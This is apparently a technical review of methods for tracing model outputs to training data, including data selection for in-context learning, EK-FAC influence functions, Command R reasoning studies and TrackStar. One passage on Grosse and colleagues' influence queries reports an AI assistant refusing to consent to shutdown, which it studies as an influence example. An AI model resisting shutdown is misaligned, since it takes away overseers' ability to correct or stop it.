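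Han and colleagues also tested each selection on the other five tasks. The SMS Spam selection did worse than random data on SST-2, AG News and Sentiment 140, by more than one standard deviation each time, which suggests that it did not improve in-context learning in general. The selections guided by SST-2 and AG News transferred much better, each beating random data by more than one standard deviation on four of the other five tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that part of in-context learning is specific to the task. Their table supports this, and it suggests that the largest gain, on SMS Spam, is also the most task-specific.

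### Choosing the best of five rounds

Han and colleagues tested a model after each of the five rounds and reported the round that scored best. They apparently chose that round separately for each pair of guiding task and test task. The selections guided by SST-2 and by SMS Spam have the same random baseline when tested on SST-2 (75.87), which implies that they are the same size, but different baselines when tested on AG News (73.24 and 73.77), which implies different sizes. The sizes could match on one test and differ on the other only if the number of rounds changed with the test.

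Picking the best of five scores afterwards makes it easier to beat random data by luck. If the selected data were no better than random and the scores followed a normal distribution, a single score would exceed the random average by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time, and the best of five independent scores would do so about 58% of the time. The five scores here are not independent, because each round adds to the previous selection, so the real figure lies between the two. It is therefore weak evidence by itself that 20 of the 36 pairs of guiding and test tasks passed the one-standard-deviation mark.

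The size of the gains is more informative. The selections for SST-2 and SMS Spam beat random data by more than four standard deviations on their own tasks, which choosing among five attempts is unlikely to produce. The Story Cloze gain is 1.5 standard deviations and could easily be luck. The AG News gain is four standard deviations, but random selections of other sizes varied about three times as much on that task. Measured against that larger variation, the AG News gain could also be luck.

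The test data also seem to include the 500 examples that guided the search, since Han and colleagues sampled them from each task and then tested on the full dataset. This probably matters less because, as with ORCA, the selected text can reflect the model's overall errors but hardly any individual answers. There is also no overlap when the guiding and test tasks differ, and some of those gains are substantial. For example, data selected with AG News raised accuracy on SST-2 to 79.04%, against 74.99% for random data. It would have been cleaner to choose the number of rounds on some of the examples and test on the rest.

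### The control without demonstrations

A model may score higher on prompts with demonstrations because it learns better from them, because it has become better at judging film reviews, or because it is more inclined to use the right label words. To distinguish these explanations, Han and colleagues tested the further-trained models on the same tasks without demonstrations. Accuracy rose by about one point on Story Cloze, did not change on SST-2, and fell slightly on the other four tasks. They conclude that the selected data help in-context learning specifically.

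This control is an improvement on ORCA, which had nothing comparable. If training had made the word "spam" more likely in every context, the answers without demonstrations should have shifted too, so a general shift toward "spam" is a less likely explanation of the SMS Spam result. The control would not detect a bias that arises only in prompts with demonstrations, such as a tendency to repeat the most recent label.

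The control can also miss real improvements. Without demonstrations or instructions, the prompt gives OPT little indication of the task, and OPT scored between 44% and 56% on the five tasks other than AG News, which is close to chance. Even if the selected data had taught OPT a good deal about sentiment, it might still have scored about 47% on SST-2 without demonstrations, because the prompt would not have made clear that the task was to classify sentiment.

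Fine-tuning can separate the two abilities better. In a related experiment, discussed below, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of a task, which teaches it what to do without demonstrations, and then compared accuracies (*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*). The same check on OPT would show whether the selected data had improved its ability to do the tasks themselves.

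### Same topic or any topic

In the second half of their paper, Han and colleagues examine what the selected sequences have in common and use this to evaluate two explanations of in-context learning.

On the first account, demonstrations help the model locate a concept it has already learned. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) worked this out for a simplified statistical model of text in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their setup, a hidden concept runs through each pretraining document, and the language model has to infer it to predict the next words well. It infers the concept shared by the demonstrations in a prompt in the same way. On the second account, which Han and colleagues take from 2022 work by Catherine Olsson and others, the model finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copies what came next. If a message in the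 prompt resembles the new one and has the label "spam", the model repeats "spam".

Han and colleagues reason that if in-context learning works by locating concepts the model already knows, the most helpful pretraining data should come from the same domain as the task, because that data supplies the relevant knowledge. They expect the topic not to matter if in-context learning works by copying patterns.

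They measured domain relevance with MAUVE, a score of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, computed from another language model's embeddings. They scored both the selected sequences and random sequences against the task texts and took the difference, repeating the comparison with 32 random draws. The difference was not significant for five of the six tasks. For the sixth, SST-2, the selected sequences resembled the task less than random ones did. One sequence selected for SMS Spam contains an unrelated news article about a Samsung virtual-reality headset.

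Han and colleagues take this to mean that the selected data teach a general way of learning from context. The result counts against the idea that OPT lacked knowledge about film reviews or spam. It is weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues, who trace the ability to infer concepts to long-range coherence in documents, because a document on any subject can be coherent. An article about headsets could train a model to infer a hidden concept just as well as a film review could. Saturation may also partly explain the result, since OPT may already predict text from the tasks' domains so well that such text produces almost no gradient.

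### A flatter distribution of tokens

The second analysis concerns how often different tokens occur. In most text a few tokens are very common and a great many occur only once or twice. Zipf's law describes this by saying that a token's frequency is roughly proportional to

1 / rank^a

where the most common token has rank 1. With a = 1, the tenth most common token occurs a tenth as often as the first. With a = 0.8 it occurs about a sixth as often, so the distribution is flatter. Han and colleagues estimated a for each sequence by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of frequency and rank. It was significantly lower in the selected sequences than in random ones for all six tasks, again over 32 random draws, with 2,000 sequences in each group.

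They describe this as a greater share of rare, long-tail tokens. They fitted the line to each sequence separately, so a token counts as rare if it occurs few times in that sequence's 2,048 tokens, even if it is common in the corpus as a whole. For example, a list of everyday words, each used once, would have a very flat distribution.

The finding fits the copying account if the unusual tokens recur. In the Samsung article, "VR", "Odyssey" and "AMOLED" each appear several times, and a model can predict a product name much better after seeing it earlier in the text. Han and colleagues say the model may learn such copying from the passage, though they warn that the patterns are sparse and hard to judge by eye. But the coefficient does not show whether any particular unusual token recurs, or whether the model could have predicted it from its earlier appearance.

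Stephanie Chan and others had found, in experiments on artificial sequences of images and labels, that in-context learning benefits from many rare classes and from a skewed, bursty distribution. The data selected for OPT agree with the first half of that finding, but are less skewed than random data. A later theoretical paper, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), finds that heavier tails in the pretraining distribution help a model select the right task, but harm generalisation when training data are limited. It does not study token counts within a passage, so it supports the OPT result only by analogy.

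### Less help from distant context

Demonstrations can stand hundreds of tokens before the question, so one might expect in-context learning to come from text in which distant context is especially useful. Han and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a longer context improves the prediction of each token:

information gain = loss with short context − loss with long context

For instance, if the longer context raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain is about 0.69. They compared short contexts averaging 128 tokens with long contexts averaging 256, 512 and 1,024. They took the losses from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, so that the gain would be a property of the text and not of the model under study. An even smaller model, OPT-350M, gave a similar trend.

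Contrary to what one might expect, longer context helped significantly less with the selected sequences than with random ones for all six tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that the selected sequences are harder because they contain distracting passages, so the model has to learn which parts of a long context matter. A prompt with demonstrations of several classes poses a similar problem. They concede that a smaller benefit from longer context does not always mean a sequence is hard in this way, since distant context can also be useless because it is irrelevant.

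This is in tension with the copying account they favour elsewhere. Text that teaches copying should contain repetitions, and a model that can copy at all should find repeated text easier to predict when it can see further back, so distant context should help more than average. In later retraining experiments, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) found that highly repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML speeds up the formation of copying mechanisms in small models.

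A more mundane explanation is saturation. Tokens that OPT already predicts well from distant context add little to the gradient, so a search at the end of training could favour text where distant context does not yet help, even if the model learned the skill from easier text. Varied text is generally harder to predict, so saturation may also partly explain the flatter token distribution, in which case the two findings are not independent.

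### From correlations to changes in the data

Han and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly correlational and propose building training data with these properties to see whether in-context learning improves. Their TweetQA result gives a reason to doubt that it would. Like the data selected for the other tasks, the data selected for TweetQA had a flatter token distribution and gained less from distant context, yet it did not improve performance on TweetQA. These properties may therefore reflect what the search picks more than what makes data useful. A search guided by prompts without demonstrations would have been a helpful comparison. If it had found the same kind of text, neither property would be specific to in-context learning.

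Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, changed the training data directly. They trained models from scratch on 306 billion tokens, placing related documents next to each other so that earlier text would help to predict later text. With 32 demonstrations, these models reached 93.2% accuracy on SST-2 and 76.0% on AG News, compared with 83.7% and 68.3% for models trained on the same documents in random order. So making distant context more useful improved in-context learning. This is a reason not to choose pretraining data for low information gain, but it does not contradict the finding on OPT, because what helps throughout pretraining may differ from what helps a finished model in 125 more updates.

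Chen and colleagues looked at parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They identified a pair by taking a training step on earlier phrases and checking whether the model then predicted the later one better. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. In-context accuracy, measured above the level of guessing, fell by these shares on average:

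| What the noise replaced | Fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parallel structures | 51.1% |
| Parallel structures other than exact repetitions | 37.9% |
| Other tokens that depend on distant context | 17.5% |
| Random tokens | 1.5% |

Fine-tuned accuracy was about the same whether parallel structures or random tokens were damaged, so the models had lost in-context learning, not the ability to do the tasks. Exact copying seems to explain only part of the effect, since in-context learning still fell substantially when the damage spared exact repetitions. Because the noise trains the model against these patterns, the experiment shows what can disrupt in-context learning, not necessarily what created it. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear how the rare tokens found in OPT's selected data relate to parallel structures.

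Copying may matter more for the kind of task used on OPT than for in-context learning in general. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model without the loss on any token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair of tokens. On 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than a copied one, its average accuracy was 19.5%, close to the 20.6% of an ordinary model. But its accuracy was much lower than the ordinary model's on sentiment (17.4% against 64.6%) and AG News (5.6% against 32.7%). When the demonstrations did not include the correct label, the ordinary model scored only 2.7% on sentiment, which suggests that it had mostly been repeating labels from the prompt.

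All six tasks used on OPT are classification tasks, and every prompt contained the correct label four times. The selected data may therefore have improved how OPT chooses among labels that appear in the prompt, which is a narrower skill than learning a new task from examples. Han and colleagues did not measure OPT's copying before and after the extra training, or test it on prompts that leave out the correct label. Either test could use the same further-trained models, without repeating the search.

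## Influence functions with curvature: what reasoning and factual answers draw on

Both ORCA searches ranked documents by the cosine between gradients, which ignores that some parameter changes raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more than others. The influence function corrects for this using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but for a model with 7 billion parameters that matrix has 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues made the correction practical for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A team at Cohere later used the same method to study whether language models solve maths problems by recalling answers or by applying procedures.

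### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC starts from a close relative of the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, so a score cannot change sign for that reason. For a language model, it can be estimated from gradients alone. One feeds in training text, draws next tokens at random from the model's own predictions, and averages the products of all pairs of entries in the resulting gradients. EK-FAC simplifies this matrix and inverts it as follows:

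1. Ignore all interactions between different layers, which leaves one block of curvature per layer.
2. Replace each block with two small matrices. Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs. The gradient for the weight that joins an input to an output is the input's value (its activation) times the slope of the loss along that output. Average the products of all pairs of inputs in an M × M matrix A, and the products of all pairs of output slopes in a P × P matrix S. The approximate block is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S.
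3. Correct the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of A and S define MP directions that do not interact in the approximate block, and the eigenvalue of each direction is its curvature. K-FAC, the simpler method, multiplies an eigenvalue of A by one of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the average squared gradient along each of them.
4. Add the damping constant λ to every eigenvalue.
5. Express the query gradient in these directions, divide each component by its damped eigenvalue, and convert the result back.

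The score is then the dot product of this corrected query gradient with a document's gradient.

Step 2 assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output slopes, and step 3 partly corrects the error when they aren't. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the input and the slope are both 2 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The average square of each is 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. But the gradient, which is the input times the slope, is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average square is 8, the value EK-FAC uses.

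EK-FAC saves memory even in a layer with four inputs and three outputs. The layer has 12 weights, so its full block has 144 entries, while EK-FAC stores 37 numbers: 16 for A, 9 for S and 12 eigenvalues. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries and takes up 32 terabytes at two bytes each. EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers, which take up 42 megabytes, still about five times as much as the weights.

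In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. On a language model with about 1.6 million parameters, they compared several methods with a reference, a slow iterative solution of the same influence formula. EK-FAC's rankings of 500 training examples had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference, compared with 0.22 for the plain gradient dot product. EK-FAC is therefore much closer to the formula than gradient similarity is, but its rankings still differed considerably from the reference, even on this tiny model. After about 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC took under four seconds per query, while the reference took 15 minutes per query.

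### Searching with models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million. The team scored only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so their scores miss any influence that passes through attention.

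Once the curvature has been estimated, the main computational burden is computing a gradient for every candidate document. One way to reduce it was to filter the corpus by keyword, using a variant of BM25, and score only the top 10,000 sequences. This misses documents that share an idea with the query but few words. The other was to compress the corrected query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each document's gradient with all of them in a single pass. Most of the experiments involved scanning at least 10 million unfiltered sequences.

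In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top sequences included a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found this shift from shared words to shared themes across many queries. They also found that a sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced its influence to almost nothing.

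Influence was concentrated but not confined to a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the outputs they studied probably came from many sequences rather than a few memorised ones.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Grosse and colleagues could not retrain such models with a document left out. They checked their estimates against a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which Bae and colleagues had proposed as a better description of what influence functions estimate in neural networks. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

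average D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε L(d; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ are the trained model's parameters, L(d; θ) is the loss on document d, ε is the extra weight on d, and the average runs over the training data. The term D is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. For ordinary language-model training, minimising D is equivalent to training on the old model's predicted probabilities in place of the real next tokens. When ε is zero, the old model is already the best solution, even if its training stopped early. When ε is slightly positive, the model improves on d as much as it can without moving far from its old predictions and parameters.

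For the 810-million-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues approximated this function with many optimisation steps and compared the results with influence estimates for 500 training sequences. Averaged over five queries, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with these results better than the gradient dot product did, and about as well as those from LiSSA, an older and much slower way of computing the correction. They found the same pattern on small networks for images and tabular data.

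Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates on five small image networks trained on handwritten digits. They deleted 20 training images, one at a time, and correlated LiSSA's estimates of the change in test loss with three measured versions of that change.

| Network | Retrained from the original random start | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
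| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about -0.44 and 0.44 could be chance, so most figures in the first two columns are indistinguishable from zero, while those in the last column are clearly different from it. Agreement on the order of the images was weaker, with rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.99.

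Bae and colleagues name three gaps between real retraining and the proximal Bregman response. The warm-start gap comes from retraining from a random start, the proximity gap from retraining without damping, and the non-convergence gap from the extra training of an unfinished model. Two true errors remain, one from treating the response as linear and one from solving the equations approximately. In most of the networks they tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

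Bae and colleagues count the non-convergence gap in favour of influence functions, because someone measuring a document's effect does not want the effect of longer training mixed in. The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss. A model trained from scratch without a document might learn the same ability from other documents, which matters a great deal when tracing where the ability came from. Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the proximal response describes training. They expect it to miss abrupt changes such as the formation of complex circuits, and a skill like arithmetic could well emerge that way. Later experiments on small models, discussed below, test K-FAC against the results of retraining.

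### Eighty questions for two Cohere models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. They took six 512-token passages from every training batch, which gave 5 million documents with about 2.5 billion tokens.

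Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions ranged from the tallest mountain to the year the Beinecke Library opened, and each model got half of them right. The reasoning questions came in two groups of 20. In one group, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. In the other, the smaller model did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Ruis and colleagues chose problem types that the model solved at least 80% of the time. They computed the influence of every document on the model's full answer, including its written steps.

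They reasoned that if a model recalls solutions, it should depend heavily on a few documents specific to each question. If it instead applies a general procedure, the same documents should each help a little with many questions of the same type.

### Correlations between questions of the same type

Ruis and colleagues correlated the two sets of 5 million influence scores for each pair of questions. In the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for two slope questions and 0.06 for two factual questions. Because unrelated questions also showed some correlation, the researchers counted the pairs within each group whose correlation exceeded the highest one between any question in the group and one outside it.

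| Questions | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations for linear equations mainly to superficial similarities. For the other reasoning questions, they take the correlations as a sign of procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to solve a type of problem.

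They also tested control questions that resemble the others but need no reasoning, such as one that states that a line's slope is −22 and then asks for the slope. For the 7B model, this control's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope questions. But the control answers are much shorter and less uniform than the worked solutions, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of procedure from that of wording. The 35B model's answers to one pair of slope questions were identical except for the numbers, and the correlation was 0.89. The 7B model's answers to another pair used the same method and reached the same answer but had different line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55.

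This sensitivity to wording follows from the formula, because answers with similar gradients must give similar scores across the corpus. The gradient of a worked solution covers all its tokens, most of which belong to stock phrases. Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations, and suggest that the attention layers, which they did not score, may determine the numbers. If so, the shared influence could be more on how the model writes out a slope calculation than on how it carries it out. Scoring only the tokens that contain intermediate results would help distinguish these two kinds of influence.

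For the 36 questions that both models answered, the correlation between the two models' document scores averaged 0.02 and was at most 0.19. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different data, but it is also possible that most individual scores are noise. High correlations between questions within one model do not rule this out, because every question uses the same document gradients and therefore shares their errors. Scoring two models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starts, would show how much of a ranking is reproducible.

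The top of the rankings is more consistent. Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that rank in the top 100 for at least one slope question and show how to calculate a slope, seven in code and 13 in mathematical notation. One is a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points. Eighteen of these documents appeared in the top 100 for the 7B model and eight for the 35B model, with six appearing for both. At least one was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. This is more direct evidence than the correlations that the method finds relevant procedures.

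### How much each document matters

Ruis and colleagues also compared the size of the scores. Because the answers differ in length, they divided each score by the answer's information content, which is the model's total loss on it in nats. Total influence per nat was usually lower for reasoning than for facts at every point in the ranking. It also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones, and both differences were larger in the 35B model. They conclude that the models rely less on any single document when they reason, and draw on a more general set of documents.

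Answer length could explain some of this despite the correction. An answer four times as long contains four times the information, but if its tokens push the parameters in unrelated directions, its gradient is only twice as large. Typical influence per nat then falls by half, regardless of how the model arrived at the answer. Worked solutions are generally longer than factual answers, so it would be useful to compare reasoning answers of different lengths.

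In the 35B model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of total influence for reasoning than for facts. The share should be smaller if reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also warn that the result could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

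### Looking for the answers

If the models recalled their answers, documents containing those answers should rank highly. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answers in the top 500 documents for each question (0.01% of the sample), using keyword searches and Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and checked the hits by hand. For this part, they divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to reduce noise.

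Answers to the factual questions turned up in the top-ranked documents for 55% of the 7B model's questions and 30% of the 35B model's, which were more obscure. The answer to the question about the tallest mountain was in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. For the reasoning questions, only two complete answers turned up for the 7B model, each with its steps in separate documents, and none for the 35B model.

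The answers to reasoning questions might be missing from the sample, so Ruis and colleagues also searched part of the remaining documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the result of a step but ranked below the top 500. This is good evidence against simple recall for arithmetic. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top documents is much weaker evidence against recall there.

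Another count makes the contrast between reasoning and facts less sharp. For the 7B model, Ruis and colleagues identified 43 documents containing the result of a reasoning step, and nine of them ranked in the top 0.02%. Of the 73 documents containing a factual answer, 35 ranked that high. For the 35B model, the figures were four of seven for reasoning steps and 15 of 17 for facts. Documents with reasoning steps rank highly less often than those with facts, but still far more often than chance would predict. One document near the top for (5 − 3) × 12 is a worksheet on the order of operations that happens to include 5 − 3. It was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably comes from the method it teaches as well as from that result.

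### Code at both ends of the ranking

For reasoning questions, StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was overrepresented among the 50 most influential documents. Its documents were 50 times as common there as in a random sample for the 7B model, and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Other code was about twice as common as expected across much of the upper ranking. For factual questions, other code was only half as common as expected in the 5,000 to 50,000 most influential documents, while Wikipedia and a collection of maths and trivia were overrepresented near the top.

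Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. But code was overrepresented to almost the same degree among the documents with the most negative influence, those predicted to make the answers less likely. It was also overrepresented for control questions that require no reasoning. The scores therefore suggest that code strongly affects the parameters behind this kind of answer, with some code making the answers more likely and some making them less likely. They do not show that adding code to a corpus would improve reasoning, and Ruis and colleagues leave open why some code helps and some harms.

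### Removing fine-tuning examples and training again

In an appendix, Ruis and colleagues tested whether their scores predict the effect of removing data. They fine-tuned a model, scored the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 50 validation examples, removed those with the highest scores, and fine-tuned the original model again. They repeated each run five times and compared the results with those from removing examples at random and by gradient similarity.

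The first rows of the table below give the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures prediction error, so higher is worse. The other rows give the percent accuracy of an older 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset with some arithmetic, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Random | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
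|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | 50 of 4,656 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 |
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP (accuracy) | 500 of 8,000 | 61 | 55 | 51 |
| DROP (accuracy) | 1,000 of 8,000 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| DROP (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57 | 43 | 38 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 1,000 of 10,000 | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81 | 79 | 74 |

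In every row, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. This test involves retraining the model, so it is stronger than comparison with the proximal Bregman response. It also shows that the scores can predict changes in accuracy, although the formula only estimates changes in loss.

The curvature correction has a clear advantage for perplexity, but its advantage for accuracy is less certain. In the perplexity experiment, removing the 300 examples chosen by EK-FAC did about three times as much damage as removing the 300 chosen by gradient similarity. When 2,000 DROP examples were removed, EK-FAC's choices lowered accuracy by 19 points more than random removal did, and gradient similarity's lowered it by 14 points more. The five-point difference is two or three questions out of 50, or about one standard deviation between runs. Ruis and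 colleagues suggest that curvature matters more with longer training, since they trained for three epochs in the perplexity experiment and only one in the others.

This supports their use of EK-FAC over gradient similarity, but only weakly supports the conclusions about pretraining. In the accuracy experiments, they removed 6% to 25% of a small dataset that the model had trained on last. A pretraining document is one of a vast number, and the model may have seen it long before training ended. Ruis and colleagues propose running the same experiment on a subset of the pretraining data for a 7B model, but say it would be extremely expensive.

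### Influence that passes through fine-tuning

Another complication is that the main experiment mixes two versions of each model. The document gradients and curvature come from the pretrained model. Ruis and colleagues took the answers and their gradients from a version that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions, because that version was much better at answering questions. They treat the curvature of fine-tuning as the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning preserves every small change from pretraining equally well.

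Bao and colleagues replace this assumption with an explicit model of fine-tuning. They suppose that it minimises the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

fine-tuning loss + (α/2) ‖θ − θₚ‖²

where θₚ are the pretrained parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a document shifts the pretrained parameters by Δ, the fine-tuned parameters shift by

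α (F + αI)⁻¹ Δ

where F is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. With α = 1, a direction with curvature 9 keeps only a tenth of the original shift, whereas a flat direction keeps all of it. The full score, leaving out the constant α, is

g(q)ᵀ (F + αI)⁻¹ H⁻¹ g(d)

with the query gradient g(q) from the fine-tuned model, and the document gradient g(d) and curvature H from the pretrained one. If F is the identity matrix, this ranks documents in the same order as the formula that Ruis and colleagues used.

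The difference could matter for their reasoning questions. Fine-tuning on worked solutions would probably create steep curvature in the directions that govern how a model sets out its steps. Bao and colleagues' formula would then attribute less influence to pretraining documents that act in those directions. Neither method scores the fine-tuning examples, which may have taught the model much of this format. Ruis and colleagues justify leaving them out by citing earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened abilities the model already had.

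Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether adding one afterwards was reasonable. In two pairs of models, the parameters moved by at most 8% of their original length, and the penalty would have added 0.018 to a final loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.005 to 0.82 in the other. This shows that the penalty is compatible with where fine-tuning ended, but not that fine-tuning would respond to a changed starting point as the formula predicts.

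Bao and colleagues tested the method by fact tracing on BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned model. With little damping, it found sentences that stated the fact more often than BM25, gradient similarity or an influence function that used only the fine-tuned model did. With more damping, the three gradient-based methods performed about equally well, as expected, because heavy damping turns them all into dot products. Even the best results were far from perfect, and Bao and colleagues did not retrain any model without the retrieved documents.

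An example from Bao and colleagues shows why finding a relevant document is not enough. A larger fine-tuned model, dolly-v2-3b, generated the claim that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that they are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie from 19th-century Kyoto, so it contradicts the answer it supposedly made more likely. Bao and colleagues had also limited the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the question, so a relevant article was likely to come first whatever the influence scores were. Methods that follow the whole path of training can also handle several training stages, but they introduce their own errors.

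### Documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues consider their most important limitation to be that they searched only a sample of the pretraining corpus. The models might depend on rare documents that contain the exact solutions, and a random sample could easily miss them. For example, if the sample held one document in a thousand, and 100 documents in the full corpus contained a solution, the chance of the sample including any of them would be about 10%. If it missed them, the highest-ranked documents would be the most influential in the sample, but not necessarily in the full corpus.

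They reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the correlations within question types are strong, and that the control questions mostly don't show them. All of this could be true even if more influential documents lay outside the sample. Their evidence from arithmetic is better, because the sample did contain documents with the results of steps, and those documents did not rank highly.

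There are several million slope questions with coordinates below 100 and a whole-number answer, and the models solved at least 80% of those that Ruis and colleagues tried, so they are very unlikely to have memorised most of the complete solutions. A model could still recall the results of single subtractions and divisions and combine them by a general method. Only a search of the full corpus could show how influential the documents containing those results are.

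## TrackStar: searching an entire 160-billion-token corpus

Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched a full pretraining corpus using a scoring method called TrackStar. They pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. They then scored all 365 million passages of C4, about 160 billion tokens, for the 8B model.

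TrackStar's main experiments are about facts. They use 5,415 queries, each with a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the correct answer. The full search does not settle where mathematical reasoning comes from, because the 8B model correctly answered only 9.7% of simple arithmetic problems such as "5+5=".

### The score, step by step

TrackStar scores a passage d for a query q by the cosine between two corrected gradients:

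score(d, q) = cos(G(d), G(q)), where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (g(z) / √V)

Here g(z) is the ordinary loss gradient, summed over tokens. The sum includes every token of a passage but only the answer tokens of a query, because the aim is to find what made the model give that answer, not what made the prompt likely. Grosse and colleagues scored only the feed-forward layers, but TrackStar uses all parameters except the token embeddings, so it also covers influence on the attention layers.

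The next step divides each entry of the gradient by √V, where V is the typical squared gradient for that parameter. Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text, and without this step they would dominate the dot product. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, their terms in the dot product are around 100 and 0.01 before the division, and both are around 1 after it. The optimiser, Adafactor, already tracks V during training, so V doesn't have to be computed separately. An Adafactor step divides by √V only once, whereas TrackStar divides both gradients by √V and so divides their product by V. This step is therefore closer to a simple curvature correction that treats each parameter separately than to an exact prediction of what a training step would do.

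Random projection, written P, makes the gradients small enough to store. TrackStar replaces each gradient with 65,536 numbers, each a random mixture of many of the original entries. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. For each block of four consecutive layers, Chang and colleagues group the gradients into two large matrices, one for the attention layers and one for the feed-forward layers, giving 16 matrices in total. They then multiply each matrix on both sides by random matrices that shrink it to 64 × 64. TrackStar computes and stores each passage's gradient once, whereas Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients instead and had to recompute the gradients of all the documents for every new set of queries.

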